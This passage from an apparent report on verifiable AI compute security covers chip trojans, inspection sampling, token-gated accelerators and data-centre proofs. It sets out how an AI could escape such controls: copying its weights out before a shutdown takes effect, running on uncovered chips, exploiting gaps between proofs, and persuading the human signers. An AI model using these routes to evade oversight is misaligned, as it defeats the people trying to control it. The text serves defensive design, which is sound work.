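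An attacker can compromise a chip through the software used to design it. *HeisenTrojans* (2023) describes a circuit design that exploits bugs in this software to run the attacker's code on the computer that opens the design. A company that licenses one component to the chip's designers could therefore attack the rest of the chip.

### A trojan the size of one gate

Yang and colleagues built a processor with a hardware trojan as small as a single gate. The trojan takes a little charge from a nearby wire each time the wire switches between 0 and 1. The charge leaks away in normal use, but if a program makes the wire switch unusually often, it builds up until the trojan changes the bit that records whether the program has full privileges. A customer with an ordinary account could then take over the machine.

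This trojan works like the hidden counter in the door lock, but it stores its count as electric charge. A digital simulation doesn't model that charge, so it can't reveal the counter. The team had the processor manufactured and confirmed that the attack worked, and a varied set of standard test programs never triggered it. In their attacker model, the designers made no mistakes, and somebody at the factory added the trojan in an empty space in the layout.

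### Tools that hide their own changes

An attacker who controls the design software could alter a chip before the factory sees it. In *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, Thompson (1984) explained how a tool can hide such a change. He altered a compiler so that it added a secret password whenever it compiled a system's login program. He then made it add both changes whenever it compiled a new version of itself. After that he could delete the changes from the compiler's source code, and every later version would still contain them. Thompson warned that the same trick could work in microcode, the lowest level of instructions inside a processor, where it "will be almost impossible to detect".

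There is now a good test for trojans in compilers. *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (Wheeler, 2009) uses a second compiler from an independent source to check a suspect compiler, A, which is said to have compiled itself from source code s. The independent compiler translates s into a program B. If A is a faithful translation of s, B does the same job as A but has different machine instructions. B then compiles s into a program C, which must be identical to A, digit for digit, because A and B do the same job and both compiled s. If A contains a trojan that is not in s, C will differ from A unless the independent compiler has a matching trojan.

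Wheeler proved this formally and tried it on four compilers, including GCC, which is widely used in industry, and a small one with a deliberate trojan. The proof holds only if the compiler always gives the same output for the same input.

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, note that chip-design software may produce a different layout each time it runs, and that a single design can occupy 20,000 to 100,000 processor cores. Instead of rerunning the software and comparing layouts, engineers could extract the circuit from the finished layout and prove that it matches the verified design. The layout software would then need no more trust than an AI that writes proofs. Engineers would have to trust the extraction program, which would need to reject any shape it didn't recognise, because the trojan in *A2* isn't a normal digital component. Baker and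 colleagues list automatic matching of a chip's scanned layout to its design among the problems that still need research.

### Looking at the chip

Inspectors have to look at finished chips to find changes made at the factory. *Red Team vs. Blue Team* (Puschner, Moos and colleagues, 2023) tested how well this works on chips from four manufacturing generations. The researchers couldn't add trojans (malicious changes) to finished chips, so one group simulated them by altering the design files, adding four cells (small ready-made blocks of circuitry) and replacing six for each chip. The other group ground and etched away the back of each chip, photographed the lowest layer with an electron microscope, and searched for mismatches between the photographs and the altered files without knowing where they were.

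| Generation | Cells on chip | Added cells found | Replaced cells found | False alarms | Imaging time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 453,850 | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 136 | 34 hours |
| 65 nm | 571,060 | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 6 | 23 hours |
| 40 nm | 917,819 | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 15 | 53 hours |
| 28 nm | 1,467,851 | 4 of 4 | 3 of 6 | 360 | 36 hours |

The group found 37 of the 40 changes. The three changes it missed were all replaced cells on the 28-nanometre chip, where a speck of dust can hide a whole row of cells. Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips* (2023) reports that the researchers hoped cleaner rooms, better microscopes and machine learning would solve the problem.

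Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026), in *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*, analysed the same images and found that this hope was only partly justified. Their method, which compares the positions of the vertical connections in each cell, found all 40 changes. But those changes were random, whereas a careful attacker would choose cells that look alike. In the 28-nanometre library, five pairs of cells with different functions have identical patterns of connections. The 90- and 40-nanometre libraries each have one such pair, and the 65-nanometre library has some near matches. Most of the pairs are opposites, in which one cell outputs 0 where the other outputs 1. A sharper image of the same layer would not help distinguish cells with the same pattern.

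The team designed, but did not manufacture, two versions of a small processor in which two or three such swaps give every program full privileges. Their remedy is to forbid the design software from using the nine cell types involved. In the 28-nanometre design, this worsened area, speed and power use by less than 0.05% each. The factory could still insert a forbidden cell, but nothing in the approved design would look like it.

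Microscopes and electrical tests miss different trojans. The trojan in *A2* escapes electrical tests because it waits for a rare signal, but it puts circuitry where the design has none, and Puschner and colleagues found every added cell with a microscope. The swaps in Dorschel and colleagues' processor escape the microscope, but they are always active, so a program that tried a forbidden operation would reveal them. Adding a rare trigger would take many more swaps. The site should therefore use both methods, although an attacker who knew this might find a trojan that escapes both.

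Dorschel and colleagues assume that the attacker only swaps one library cell for another. A hostile factory could also alter the impurities that make a transistor work without changing the transistor's shape. Some microscopes can detect this, but scanning a whole chip would be slow and expensive. The researchers write that no practical defence exists against an attacker with no restrictions. Inspection can therefore rule out only specified kinds of change.

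The inspected areas were also only between one and two square millimetres. At the pace of the 28-nanometre scan, one microscope would need about 3.4 years to scan the lowest layer of an 800-square-millimetre accelerator, and leading accelerators have much smaller features. Baker and colleagues suggest using many microscopes at once and scanning only the components that matter for security. Inspectors who scanned only those components would also have to confirm that the rest of the chip depended on them, in case they were decoys.

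The small module that holds the site's keys is a better subject for inspection. It doesn't have to be fast, so the supplier could make it as a separate chip, using an older manufacturing process with larger features. The operator could also require approval from two modules made in different factories, so that a trojan in one could not grant approval alone. The accelerators would still need some inspection, because an altered accelerator could run a different program from the one that was authorised.

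### How many chips to destroy

Microscope inspection destroys the chip, so inspectors can examine only a sample. Suppose the site receives a batch of N = 10,000 chips, K of which have a change that the microscope would show. If the inspectors destroy n chips chosen at random, each altered chip escapes with probability 1 − n/N, and the chance that they all escape is approximately

(1 − n/N)^K.

| Altered chips | Chips to destroy for a 99% chance of finding one | Chance of finding one after destroying 450 |
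|---|---|---|
| 100 | about 450 | 99% |
| 10 | about 3,700 | 37% |
| 1 | 9,900 | 4.5% |

These figures assume that inspectors recognise every altered chip they examine. If they recognised an altered chip only half the time, they would have to destroy about 900 chips to have a 99% chance of catching at least one of 100 altered ones. If the attacker used look-alike cells, inspectors might destroy the whole batch and find nothing.

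The number of altered chips depends on the method of attack. A change to the masks affects every chip printed with them, so examining one chip would be enough to find it. Such a change is also hard to keep secret. A person with manufacturing experience told Baker and colleagues that many employees would normally know of a mask change, because it needs several approvals and leaves a paper trail. A careful attacker would therefore prefer to use an altered mask for a single wafer, or to swap a few chips during shipping.

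Inspectors are more likely to catch an altered wafer if they destructively inspect one chip from every wafer. If each wafer holds 60 chips, the batch comes from about 167 wafers, and inspecting that many chips would reveal any wafer that was altered throughout. This requires trustworthy records of which wafer each chip came from. Inspectors should also choose the chips after delivery, using physical dice, because an attacker who could predict the choice would keep the altered chips out of the sample.

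Even so, a 99% chance of detection is much weaker than a proof. That figure applies if the attacker altered at least 100 chips, so it isn't the probability that a batch that passes is clean. An attacker who knows that the inspectors destroy 450 chips can alter ten and escape detection 63% of the time. The site claim covers every accelerator, so one altered chip could make it false. Sampling can only support a weaker claim, for instance that fewer than 100 of the 10,000 chips have changes that the microscope can show.

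Inspection that left chips intact would close this gap, because inspectors could examine every chip the site planned to use. Dorschel and colleagues report that sufficiently detailed X-ray imaging still needs a synchrotron, a large particle accelerator, and that infrared imaging is too coarse. Inspecting every chip would still miss alterations that the method can't show, but an attacker could no longer rely on altering only a few chips.

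### Counting what the factory makes

A perfect chip can also be a threat if nobody knows it exists. The factory could make more accelerators than it reports, and an AI could use the extra ones outside anyone's controls. Inspectors can compare what goes into the factory with what comes out. If the factory starts W wafers with d chips on each, then

W × d = D + I + R,

where D is the number of chips delivered, I the number that inspectors destroyed and R the number of rejects. For example, 200 wafers of 60 chips make 12,000, which might be 10,000 delivered, 450 destroyed and 1,550 rejected. If somebody labels 50 working chips as rejects and takes them away, the storeroom will hold only 1,500. The inspectors will notice if they count the rejects themselves and check that they are real chips.

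An unrecorded wafer doesn't show up in the equation, so inspectors would have to compare W with the wafer supplier's deliveries and with sealed counters on the printing machines. Engineers could prove that the record-keeping software never deletes an entry, but they would still need cameras, guards and honest staff to ensure that each entry matches a real wafer. Baker and colleagues recommend whistleblower programmes and interviews because a hidden operation usually needs many people, though these methods become less useful as factories automate.

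Baker and colleagues cite an estimate that Nvidia would ship 1.5 to 2 million of its H100 accelerators in 2024. An unnoticed 1% error in a count of 2 million would be 20,000 chips, enough to fill the example site twice.

Designers once hoped to enforce the count through the chips themselves. In logic locking, they add gates that make the circuit work properly only with a secret key, which they load after the chips leave the factory. Any extra chips would be useless without the key. Locking should also make trojans harder to plant, because the factory can't tell exactly what the circuit does.

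In 2015 Pramod Subramanyan, Sayak Ray and Sharad Malik broke the leading locking schemes with a solver, a program that finds values satisfying a logical formula. Suppose a circuit should output 1 only when its inputs a and b are both 1. The designer adds a two-digit key. If the first digit is 1, it flips a, and if the second is 1, it flips the output. The attacker has the locked design and one working chip bought on the open market.

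| Key | Output for a = 1, b = 1 | Output for a = 1, b = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 00 | 1 | 0 |
| 01 | 0 | 1 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 11 | 1 | 1 |

The working chip outputs 1 for the first pair of inputs, which rules out 01 and 10. It outputs 0 for the second, which rules out 11 and leaves the correct key, 00. For a large circuit, the attacker uses the solver to find an input for which two possible keys give different outputs, then tries it on the working chip and rules out the keys that give the wrong output. The attacker repeats this until the remaining keys all give the same results. If each trial halves the number of keys, 128 trials are enough for a 128-bit key. Such formulas can be very slow to solve in the worst case, but the ones from locked circuits were often easy.

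Designers responded with locks for which each trial rules out very few keys. But a wrong key then gives the right output for almost every input, so an unlicensed chip nearly works. *TroLLoc* (2024) still combines locking with layout changes to defend against trojans. Locking is a more plausible defence against trojans in a chip's first production run, when the attacker has no working chip to test. It would not help the example site much, whose attacker has read the design documents and already knows what the circuit does.

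### Keeping outsiders out of the plant

On the evening of 3 August 2018, a virus spread through the Taiwanese factories of TSMC, the largest contract chipmaker. TSMC wrote in its annual report that the virus had arrived inside a new piece of equipment and that firewalls had failed to contain it. It infected more than 10,000 machines, according to Security Affairs. TSMC had recovered about 80% of the affected equipment by the afternoon of 5 August, and TSMC (2018) expected the stoppage to cost about 3% of that quarter's revenue. SecurityWeek later reported the loss as 2%.

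The virus was a variant of WannaCry, which had been spreading around the world since 2017, and nobody had aimed it at TSMC. It was also easy to detect because it stopped production. A capable attacker with the same access could leave the machines running and change what they made.

SEMI published two security standards in 2022. E187 sets basic requirements for new factory equipment, and E188 covers checking equipment for malware before it joins the factory's network. The standards address the mistakes at TSMC, but a malware scan is unlikely to recognise software that a superhuman attacker wrote for one factory. A conference session summarised by SEMI (2026) described older machines as indispensable to production and among a factory's most vulnerable equipment.

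Attacks on the industry continued in 2026. Advantest, a leading maker of chip-testing machines, detected a ransomware attack on 15 February (Help Net Security, *Japanese chip-testing toolmaker Advantest suffers ransomware attack*, 2026). In March, attackers encrypted files at the Singapore subsidiary of the testing company Trio-Tech and later disclosed some of its data (The Record, *California-based semiconductor testing company reports ransomware attack to SEC*, 2026). These attackers apparently wanted money, but the companies they attacked are also important to the site because testing determines which chips pass.

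An attacker can stop a factory without controlling any of its machines. On 6 December 2026 the battery maker LG Energy Solution detected an attack and shut down its networks as a precaution, which halted production worldwide. Antoniuk (2026) reports in *Battery giant LG Energy Solution restarts some factories after cyberattack halts production* that the company had found no evidence of attackers controlling its plants, and that seven of its 15 factories had restarted by the next day after security checks. If such a company had a proof that no message from the office network could reach the machines, it might be able to keep them running during an attack.

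To prove this for a chip factory, engineers could define a command as any message that changes what a machine does to a wafer. One-way links like the substation's would let readings out, but recipes, the settings for each manufacturing step, still have to come in. A small verified computer in front of each machine could accept a recipe only if two people had signed it and every setting was within a fixed range. The equipment makers' engineers could no longer adjust the machines remotely. They would read the diagnostics and tell a technician at the plant what to change, which would slow repairs.

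This proof would not cover software already inside a machine when it arrives, as happened at TSMC. Such a machine could alter wafers without receiving any message. Isolation would stop it from infecting neighbouring machines or taking new instructions, so the attacker would have to plan the whole change before delivery. Inspectors would have to find that change by examining the chips.

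## Securing the data centre and accounting for all computing power

Once the inspected chips are in place, the operator has to control what runs on them. Customers' requests reach the accelerators only through many layers of software and firmware, and nobody has proved most of those layers correct. The operator also has to support claim 6, that the controls cover every chip on site. Even then, an AI could use chips elsewhere.

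### From a request to an accelerator

*AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a draft from the US standards agency NIST, describes a layout in which a gateway receives a customer's training job and an identity system checks what the customer may do. A scheduler chooses the machines. On each machine, a hypervisor (also called a virtual machine monitor) keeps the job apart from other customers' jobs. A driver passes the work to the accelerator, whose own firmware carries it out, and a fast network connects thousands of accelerators.

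Each machine also contains a management controller, a small separate computer that lets administrators restart the machine or replace its firmware remotely. It works independently of the operating system, so an attacker who controls it can bypass most of the machine's other defences. Some firmware attacks survive after the operator wipes the disks and reinstalls everything.

| Layer | What an attacker could do with it | What people have proved |
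|---|---|---|
| Identity system | Submit jobs as somebody else | In a model of Amazon's Cedar rule language, a rule that forbids an action always overrides one that allows it |
| Scheduler | Start jobs that nobody ordered | Some add-ons for Kubernetes, a widely used scheduler, eventually do what the administrator requested |
| Hypervisor | Read or change other customers' jobs | Amazon's isolation engine keeps virtual machines apart |
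| Start-up firmware | Load altered software whenever the machine starts | Amazon's first start-up code never misuses memory |
| Network | Intercept or redirect traffic | Some encryption protocols and their code are correct |
| Management controller | Restart the machine or replace its firmware | No published proof of a whole controller |
| Accelerator driver and firmware | Run a different program from the one requested | No published proof of a whole driver or its firmware |

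The hypervisor has the most advanced proof in commercial use. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, now runs its Nitro Isolation Engine on all servers with its Graviton5 processor. PLDI's *Deep dive into the AWS Nitro Isolation Engine* explains that engineers designed the engine for verification from the start. They used Isabelle/HOL, the proof assistant also used to verify seL4, to prove that the engine follows its specification and isolates virtual machines from one another. The Mainstream's *AWS launches Graviton5 with 192 cores and formally verified VM isolation technology* reports that the proof has more than 330,000 lines.

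Amazon kept the verified part small by leaving the older hypervisor to create, schedule and move virtual machines. The engine checks any of these actions that affect a customer's machine. Researchers at Columbia University used a similar design in 2021 for KVM, the hypervisor built into Linux, with a verified core of about 3,800 lines. Both proofs cover general-purpose processors, not accelerators. They also cover only the separation between virtual machines, which would not prevent an AI from running without permission in a virtual machine of its own.

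Start-up firmware has to prove to others what software a machine has loaded. The chip's root of trust, a component the rest of the system must rely on, measures each piece of software before it runs. In 2021 researchers at Microsoft and the University of California, Davis published DICE\*, a program that does this on a small device. They proved that it is correct, never misuses memory and doesn't leak its secrets through timing. DICE\* records which software a device loaded, but that software can still contain flaws.

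Galois' *High Voltage* describes an attempt to verify about 1,200 lines of WireGuard, Linux's encrypted networking software, that set up a connection. Verification of accelerators is further behind. Nvidia has written some security-critical firmware in SPARK, a language whose tools can prove the absence of certain errors, but this covers only a fraction of the code that controls a GPU. Guo and Tomlinson warn that an accelerator may not clear its memory between jobs, so one customer could read another's leftover data.

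The data centre doesn't need a proof for every layer, because a small verified module beside each accelerator can block any unauthorised program that a hijacked scheduler submits. The accelerator's firmware is harder to exclude from the trusted computing base, because it could run one program while reporting another.

### RAND's five security levels

The AI industry usually describes its security goals in terms of levels, not proofs. Nevo, Karpur and colleagues (2024), in a report for the research organisation RAND, defined five levels for protecting a model's weights from theft. The report distinguishes 38 kinds of attack, according to Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary from the company that co-wrote it. Each level corresponds to an attacker with roughly these resources:

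| Level | Attacker | People | Time | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateur | 1 | days | $1,000 |
| 2 | Professional looking for easy targets | 1 | weeks | $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal group or insider | 10 | months | $1 million |
| 4 | Leading state agency, ordinary operation | 100 | a year | $10 million |
| 5 | Leading state agency, top priority | 1,000 | years | $1 billion |

Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues published *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, the first draft of a standard for level five, in March 2026. They wrote it for a task force, founded a year earlier, that includes security staff from the leading AI companies. The most sensitive machines would sit in "weight enclaves", isolated areas where only signed code can run, inside a network with no outside connections. Data sent between buildings would pass through two encryption devices from different suppliers. The buildings would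 be shielded against radio leaks, and no one could enter the most sensitive areas alone.

Current accelerators do not meet the draft's requirements. Thiergart and colleagues note that Nvidia's Blackwell chips rely on a protected area of the main processor to isolate their memory and check their code, whereas the draft requires the accelerator to do this itself. Makers also exclude physical attacks from their attacker models, as they did for the enclave attacks described earlier. Another gap is what the draft calls composition attacks, in which an attacker combines individually authorised operations to do something nobody authorised. The site claim has the same weakness if the two parties sign small pieces of code separately, so their signatures should also cover the order of the pieces.

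The task force wants AI companies to be able to reach level five by 2028 or 2029, and to switch it on within six months of deciding to. This suggests that none of them has reached it yet. When Anthropic introduced stricter protections in May 2025, it said they were not designed to stop state programmes that specifically targeted the company. For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 leaders and experts what the field most needed. Formal verification of security properties ranked ninth in importance, behind confidential computing (running code in enclaves) at fourth and a tamper-proof module for weights at eighth.

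A site at level five would be much harder to break into, but the level is a judgement about cost, not a proof. Thiergart and colleagues describe it as security that "could plausibly thwart" the strongest states. That judgement may not hold for an AI. If each accelerator at the example site ran one copy of an AI as capable as a skilled attacker, there would be ten times as many attackers as level five allows for. The draft notes that a model may try to sabotage research or copy itself out, but leaves measures specific to that threat for later versions.

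The levels and proofs can be combined. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes small facilities that only run finished models, with one-way links and formally verified protocols between their parts. It recommends them for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. Their fixed software, limited connections and restricted physical access make them less suitable for general use. RAND thinks proven technology is enough to build one today, and urges detailed design and prototyping.

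### Chips that need permission to keep running

The site claim requires an accelerator that stops when its authorisation runs out, which is a more specific requirement than a high security level. The physicist Anthony Aguirre proposed such a chip in 2022, in *Crypto-fed Computation*. It would need a steady supply of cryptographic keys and would become idle, or switch off, without them. Tegmark and Omohundro credit him with the idea behind what they call throttled AI. Under this scheme, a regulator might issue tokens to an approved project, which would distribute them among its machines.

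Aguirre sketched three versions. In the first, a chip spends digital coins from a wallet that someone else refills. He was unsure how to stop an attacker from faking the evidence that the chip had spent a coin. In the second, the chip sends a signed request to a controller, which replies with signed permission. In the third, the factory stores a list of fingerprints in the chip, and each secret number that matches one of them unlocks a fixed amount of computation.

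The third version is simple and needs little storage. At one secret number every ten minutes, a chip uses 52,560 a year, and their fingerprints take up about 1.7 megabytes. Reading the list doesn't reveal the secret numbers, which is an advantage over one-time tags. But a good enough mathematician might be able to work backwards from the fingerprints, and the numbers don't say which program may run. The second version suits the site claim better. In the site's case, it could work like this:

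1. The module beside an accelerator picks a random 128-digit binary number. It sends this number to the two parties, together with its own identity and the program's fingerprint.
2. Each party that approves returns an authorisation for exactly those three items.
3. The module checks both authorisations and lets the accelerator run until 9 minutes and 54 seconds after it picked the number, by its own timer.

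Nobody can sign for the random number before the module picks it, except by guessing it, which has a 2⁻¹²⁸ chance of success. Both authorisations must therefore be newer than the number, so they are at most ten minutes old when the accelerator stops, even if the timer runs 1% slow. The module needs only this timer, so an attacker gains nothing by interfering with the site's official clock.

Aguirre noticed that a chip might request more keys than it needs and save them for later. This scheme also makes such a stockpile useless, because an authorisation works only for the module's latest number. The accelerator must also stop if the timer stops. Engineers could have the module send a continuous signal, and have the accelerator's clock or power shut off when that signal ends.

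The module must still identify which program the accelerator is running. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes a possible solution, a "guarantee processor" next to the accelerator. Both would sit inside a sealed enclosure that permanently disables the accelerator if somebody tampers with it. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) focuses on a design called an interlock, in which the guarantee processor has direct access to the accelerator's data.

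With an interlock, the module could load the program and its weights itself and calculate the fingerprint from what it loads. The accelerator's firmware would have no other source of programs. This would narrow the accelerator problem, but the proof would still have to show that a customer's data can't turn an authorised program into a different one. A driver flaw or Rowhammer might make that possible.

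### Minute ten

Suppose each module requests a new authorisation every five minutes, so that one lost message doesn't stop its accelerator. Each party then answers about 33 requests a second. If both parties stop signing at noon, each module made its last successful request between 11:55 and noon. The first accelerators stop at about 12:05 and the last by 12:10. A training job that needs all of them will probably fail at 12:05, though the operator can restart it from a saved copy once the parties start signing again.

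The AI's weights are still on the disks after minute ten, and the AI has had up to ten minutes to detect that the tokens have stopped. In that time it could send out 750 gigabytes over a 10-gigabit link, which may be enough for a copy of itself. The off switch therefore works much better alongside the draft standard's physical limit on how fast data can leave the weight enclave. At 1 megabit per second, the AI could send only 75 megabytes in ten minutes, and a terabyte of weights would take 93 days.

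This limit holds however clever the attacker is, but it applies to data and not to ideas. As Thiergart and colleagues point out, it works only if the model is much larger than the answers that legitimately leave the enclave. An AI might compress its weights or send out a short program that rebuilds some of its abilities elsewhere.

Aguirre would let some chips drop to a low speed instead of stopping, so that ordinary work could continue. Chips at this site must stop completely, because even a slow unauthorised program would make the site claim false.

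### Who controls the tokens

Blocking the renewals would shut the site down, which the site claim permits. The problem is bigger if hundreds of sites depend on the same issuer, because an attacker who disabled the issuer's network could stop all of them within ten minutes, including any that hospitals or power companies relied on. Tokens that lasted a day would keep sites running through most network failures, but they would also let a runaway AI keep computing for up to a day.

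Whoever issues the tokens has considerable power even without an attack. In *How to not build AGI*, a chapter of *Keep the Future Human* (2025), Aguirre concedes that at the national level his scheme looks much like nationalising computation. The company that sells the chips would control them by default. He suggests requiring signatures from N out of M parties. Baker and colleagues likewise want several parties to approve any enforcement action.

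Choosing N and M involves a compromise between preventing unauthorised use and preventing obstruction. An attacker who controls N of the M parties can authorise anything, and one who controls M − N + 1 can block everything. The site requires two out of two, so an attacker needs both parties to run a program but only one to stop it. With two out of three, the attacker needs two parties for either. The two thresholds always add up to M + 1, so raising both requires more parties. No choice of N and M helps if the parties agree with one another and rule unjustly, because a proof about signatures can't solve that political problem.

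Chips already in use are a more practical obstacle, because a token system has no effect on an accelerator that doesn't need tokens. Baker and colleagues think some external devices, such as sensors or taps on the network between chips, could be added to existing machines. But these devices would mainly detect violations, while a module that enforces the ten-minute limit needs control over the accelerator's power or clock. The example site hasn't bought its chips yet, so the operator can make such control a condition of purchase.

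### Finding every chip

Claim 6 requires a complete list of the site's accelerators. Inspectors can compare serial numbers with the factory's records and walk along the racks, but an attacker might have hidden some chips in disguised equipment. Measuring power provides a second check. The accelerators draw about 12 megawatts, or 1.2 kilowatts each with their supporting equipment. If the combined error in the meter readings and the estimate of the authorised jobs' power use is within 1%, comparing the two can reveal a hidden group of more than 100 chips. A smaller group could go unnoticed, so physical inspection is still necessary.

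Chips can also disappear after delivery. Aguirre describes a way to check a chip's location. A station sends the chip a random number, which the chip signs with a secret key, and times how long the signed answer takes to return. Nothing travels faster than light, so an answer that arrives within 2 milliseconds must have come from less than 300 kilometres away. Delays can make the chip seem farther away than it is, but never nearer. The method depends on the key staying inside the chip. Somebody who extracts the key can leave it near the station and take the chip anywhere.

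He also suggests giving each chip a fixed list of other chips it may connect to. Training a large model currently requires very fast links between many chips, so stolen accelerators that could not connect to one another would be much less useful.

### Machines outside the proof

All seven claims could hold at the example site while an AI ran on someone else's accelerators. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in January 2026 that the world's AI chips had the combined computing power of more than 15 million of Nvidia's H100s. If the example site uses H100s, it has less than 0.07% of that, and a hundred such sites would have less than 7%.

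Proved, token-fed hardware covers effectively none of today's computing power, since the modules are still a proposal. Its share could grow quickly because so few companies make the chips. Aguirre notes that ASML alone makes the machines needed to print them, TSMC manufactures the vast majority, and a handful of companies, including Nvidia, AMD and Google, design them. An agreement among these companies and their governments could cover most new accelerators, but not those from Chinese manufacturers unless China took part.

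Suppose the world's total doubles every year, which is slower than its recent growth, and that from some date 90% of new computing power comes with the controls. If nobody retires or modifies the old chips, this is what happens:

| Years after the start | Share covered | Computing power not covered (millions of H100s) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 15 |
| 1 | 45% | 16.5 |
| 3 | 79% | 25.5 |
| 5 | 87% | 61.5 |

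The share covered by the controls rises to 87%, yet the amount outside them quadruples. Retiring old chips would reduce that amount, but the 10% of new chips without controls would soon matter more. The amount matters more than the share to an AI looking for somewhere to run. After three years, the computing power outside the controls would still equal that of 2,550 example sites.

Better algorithms make the remaining machines more useful. Aguirre cites a study in which the computing power needed for a given performance at image recognition fell by a factor of 2.5 each year. If the same were true of the most capable AI systems, a job that needs 10,000 accelerators today would need about 640 in three years. Those 640 would draw under 0.8 megawatts, which is much easier to hide than the 12 megawatts that 10,000 draw.

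Governments could try to find the machines that the controls don't reach. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) concludes that states could verify rules on AI in data centres within a few years, with a serious effort that included installing special verification hardware. Baker and colleagues are also hopeful, but expect that determined states could get around the technical methods until research makes substantial progress. Their analysis concerns thousands of chips running for months, so a group of 640 chips might fall below the threshold.

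An AI might eventually avoid using human hardware. One critic of Omohundro's proposals imagined an AI that builds its own infrastructure underground or in space, using self-replicating machines. This would require far better robots than today's. Chip factories would be especially hard to reproduce, since only one company can currently make the most advanced machines for printing chips. But an AI that had already taken over ordinary accelerators could use them to work on these problems.

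Omohundro agrees that hidden AIs could be a huge problem. To find them, he imagines large networks of sensors whose hardware provably reports nothing unless it detects a specified situation, such as an undeclared data centre. Rival countries might accept such sensors on their territory because the proof would protect their other secrets. He admits that he doesn't yet understand well how this would play out. The sensors would also need a specification of what an undeclared data centre looks like, and an AI could design its machines to look like something else.

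His designs for a safe final state require every AI to run on a single proven infrastructure, and he considers the period before that the most dangerous. Until then, an AI that can't enter the proven sites can go to unproven ones. Protecting the largest sites first would deprive the AI of the most computing power per site, but would leave many smaller sites unprotected, and their operators are less likely to have the staff or money for a proof.

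## Joining the proofs: people, updates and leftover assumptions

Even if engineers finish every proof described so far, each depends on conditions that somebody else has to meet. The checking software needs a processor that matches its model, and the module beside each accelerator needs a timer that runs at most 1% slow. If two teams understand such a condition differently, both proofs can be valid while the site claim is false, and a capable attacker would look for these mismatches.

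### Assume-guarantee reasoning

To join proofs safely, engineers can write each one in this form:

*If the component's surroundings satisfy A, the component satisfies G.*

They then have to show that the guarantees of the neighbouring components are enough to make A true. Computer scientists call this assume-guarantee reasoning. For example, three teams at the site might prove these statements:

- If the timer runs at most 1% slow, the module stops the accelerator within ten minutes unless both parties renew.
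- If the cabinet is no hotter than 60°C, the timer runs at most 1% slow.
- If the cabinet gets hotter than 70°C, the module switches itself off.

The third statement was supposed to guarantee the temperature condition the second depends on, but it leaves a gap of ten degrees. An AI that controlled the building's cooling could hold the cabinet at 65°C. If the timer ran 5% slow at that temperature, its 9 minutes and 54 seconds would last about 10 minutes and 25 seconds, and the site claim would be false even though none of the three proofs contains a mistake. Anyone who compares the three statements can see the fix, which is to make the module switch off at 60°C.

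Proofs that depend on each other need more care because they can be circular. Suppose the signers approve an update if the module's log shows that the update passed its tests, and the log is accurate as long as the module runs approved software. Both statements can be true of a module that already runs malicious software, because the signers may rely on its false log to approve more. The argument works only if each step relies on earlier steps alone. Inspectors check the first version by hand, and each version then tests the next one before handing over control.

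### The flaw in WPA2

The WPA2 protocol protects Wi-Fi networks around the world. When a phone joins a network, it exchanges four messages with the router to agree on a fresh key. It then encrypts each packet of data using the key and a packet number. As Vanhoef and Piessens (2018) explain in *Release the Kraken*, both the key exchange and the encryption had security proofs. The proof for the exchange showed that the key stays secret. The encryption is safe only if the phone never uses the same packet number twice with the same key.

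In 2017 Vanhoef and Piessens showed how to make a phone do exactly that:

1. The phone receives the third message, installs the key and starts numbering its packets from the beginning.
2. An attacker between the phone and the router blocks the phone's fourth message.
3. The router concludes that its third message got lost, and sends it again.
4. The phone installs the same key again and restarts the numbering.

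Two packets with the same number get the same scrambling digits, so an attacker who can guess the contents of one packet can work out those digits and read the other. The attacker never learns the key, so the proof about the four messages is still valid, but it did not cover when or how often the phone installs the key. Some Linux and Android devices were even less secure. The Wi-Fi standard suggested erasing the key from memory after installing it, which is usually good practice, so on these devices the second installation used a key made entirely of zeros.

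Vanhoef (2017) pointed out in *Key Reinstallation Attacks* that, apart from password guessing, nobody had found an attack on the WPA2 handshake in over a decade. The IEEE 802.11 standard runs to more than 3,000 pages. Cremers, Kiesl and Medinger (2020), in *A Formal Analysis of IEEE 802.11's WPA2*, suggest that nobody had analysed the whole protocol because several of its mechanisms share the same counters and interact in unpredictable ways. Even a power-saving mode turned out to affect security. The example site's designers can avoid such interactions by giving each key, counter and timer only one purpose.

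### Persuading the signers

No one can write an exact model of the people at the site. Computers can sign the renewals, but people have to decide which programs those computers may sign for. If an attacker deceives those people once, the computers will keep renewing the attacker's program until somebody notices.

AI models are already better than skilled people at changing minds in text conversations. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, report that elite debaters, including four world champions, moved opinions on UK policies by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, and AI models moved them by 4.6 points more. In another experiment, people could donate from a £1 bonus. Professional fundraisers increased the average donation by 6.6p, and AI increased it by 21.3p.

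The AI's advantage appears to come from how much information it presents. The models made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, and listeners could barely tell true claims from false ones. A model limited to a debater's message length and speed made about 12 claims and did no better than debaters who had trained against the AI. The site could therefore limit every request to the signers to a short form, though an AI limited in this way would still argue as well as an elite debater.

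Covert persuasion has had much less effect. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, gave some of their 3,160 participants a chatbot that argued against the user's opinion of universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. Eight weeks of this moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for one openly persuasive conversation. The subject rarely came up, and 40% of the chatbot's users never had a conversation that mentioned it. Signers are easier to reach because reading requests is part of their job, but the result still supports restricting who can contact them.

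An attacker might also build a relationship with someone before making a request. In *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025), 22 people chatted for a week with two partners, one human and one AI, both presented as human. People complied with a request from the AI partner 46% of the time, compared with 18% for the human partner. These figures are rough because the study had so few participants.

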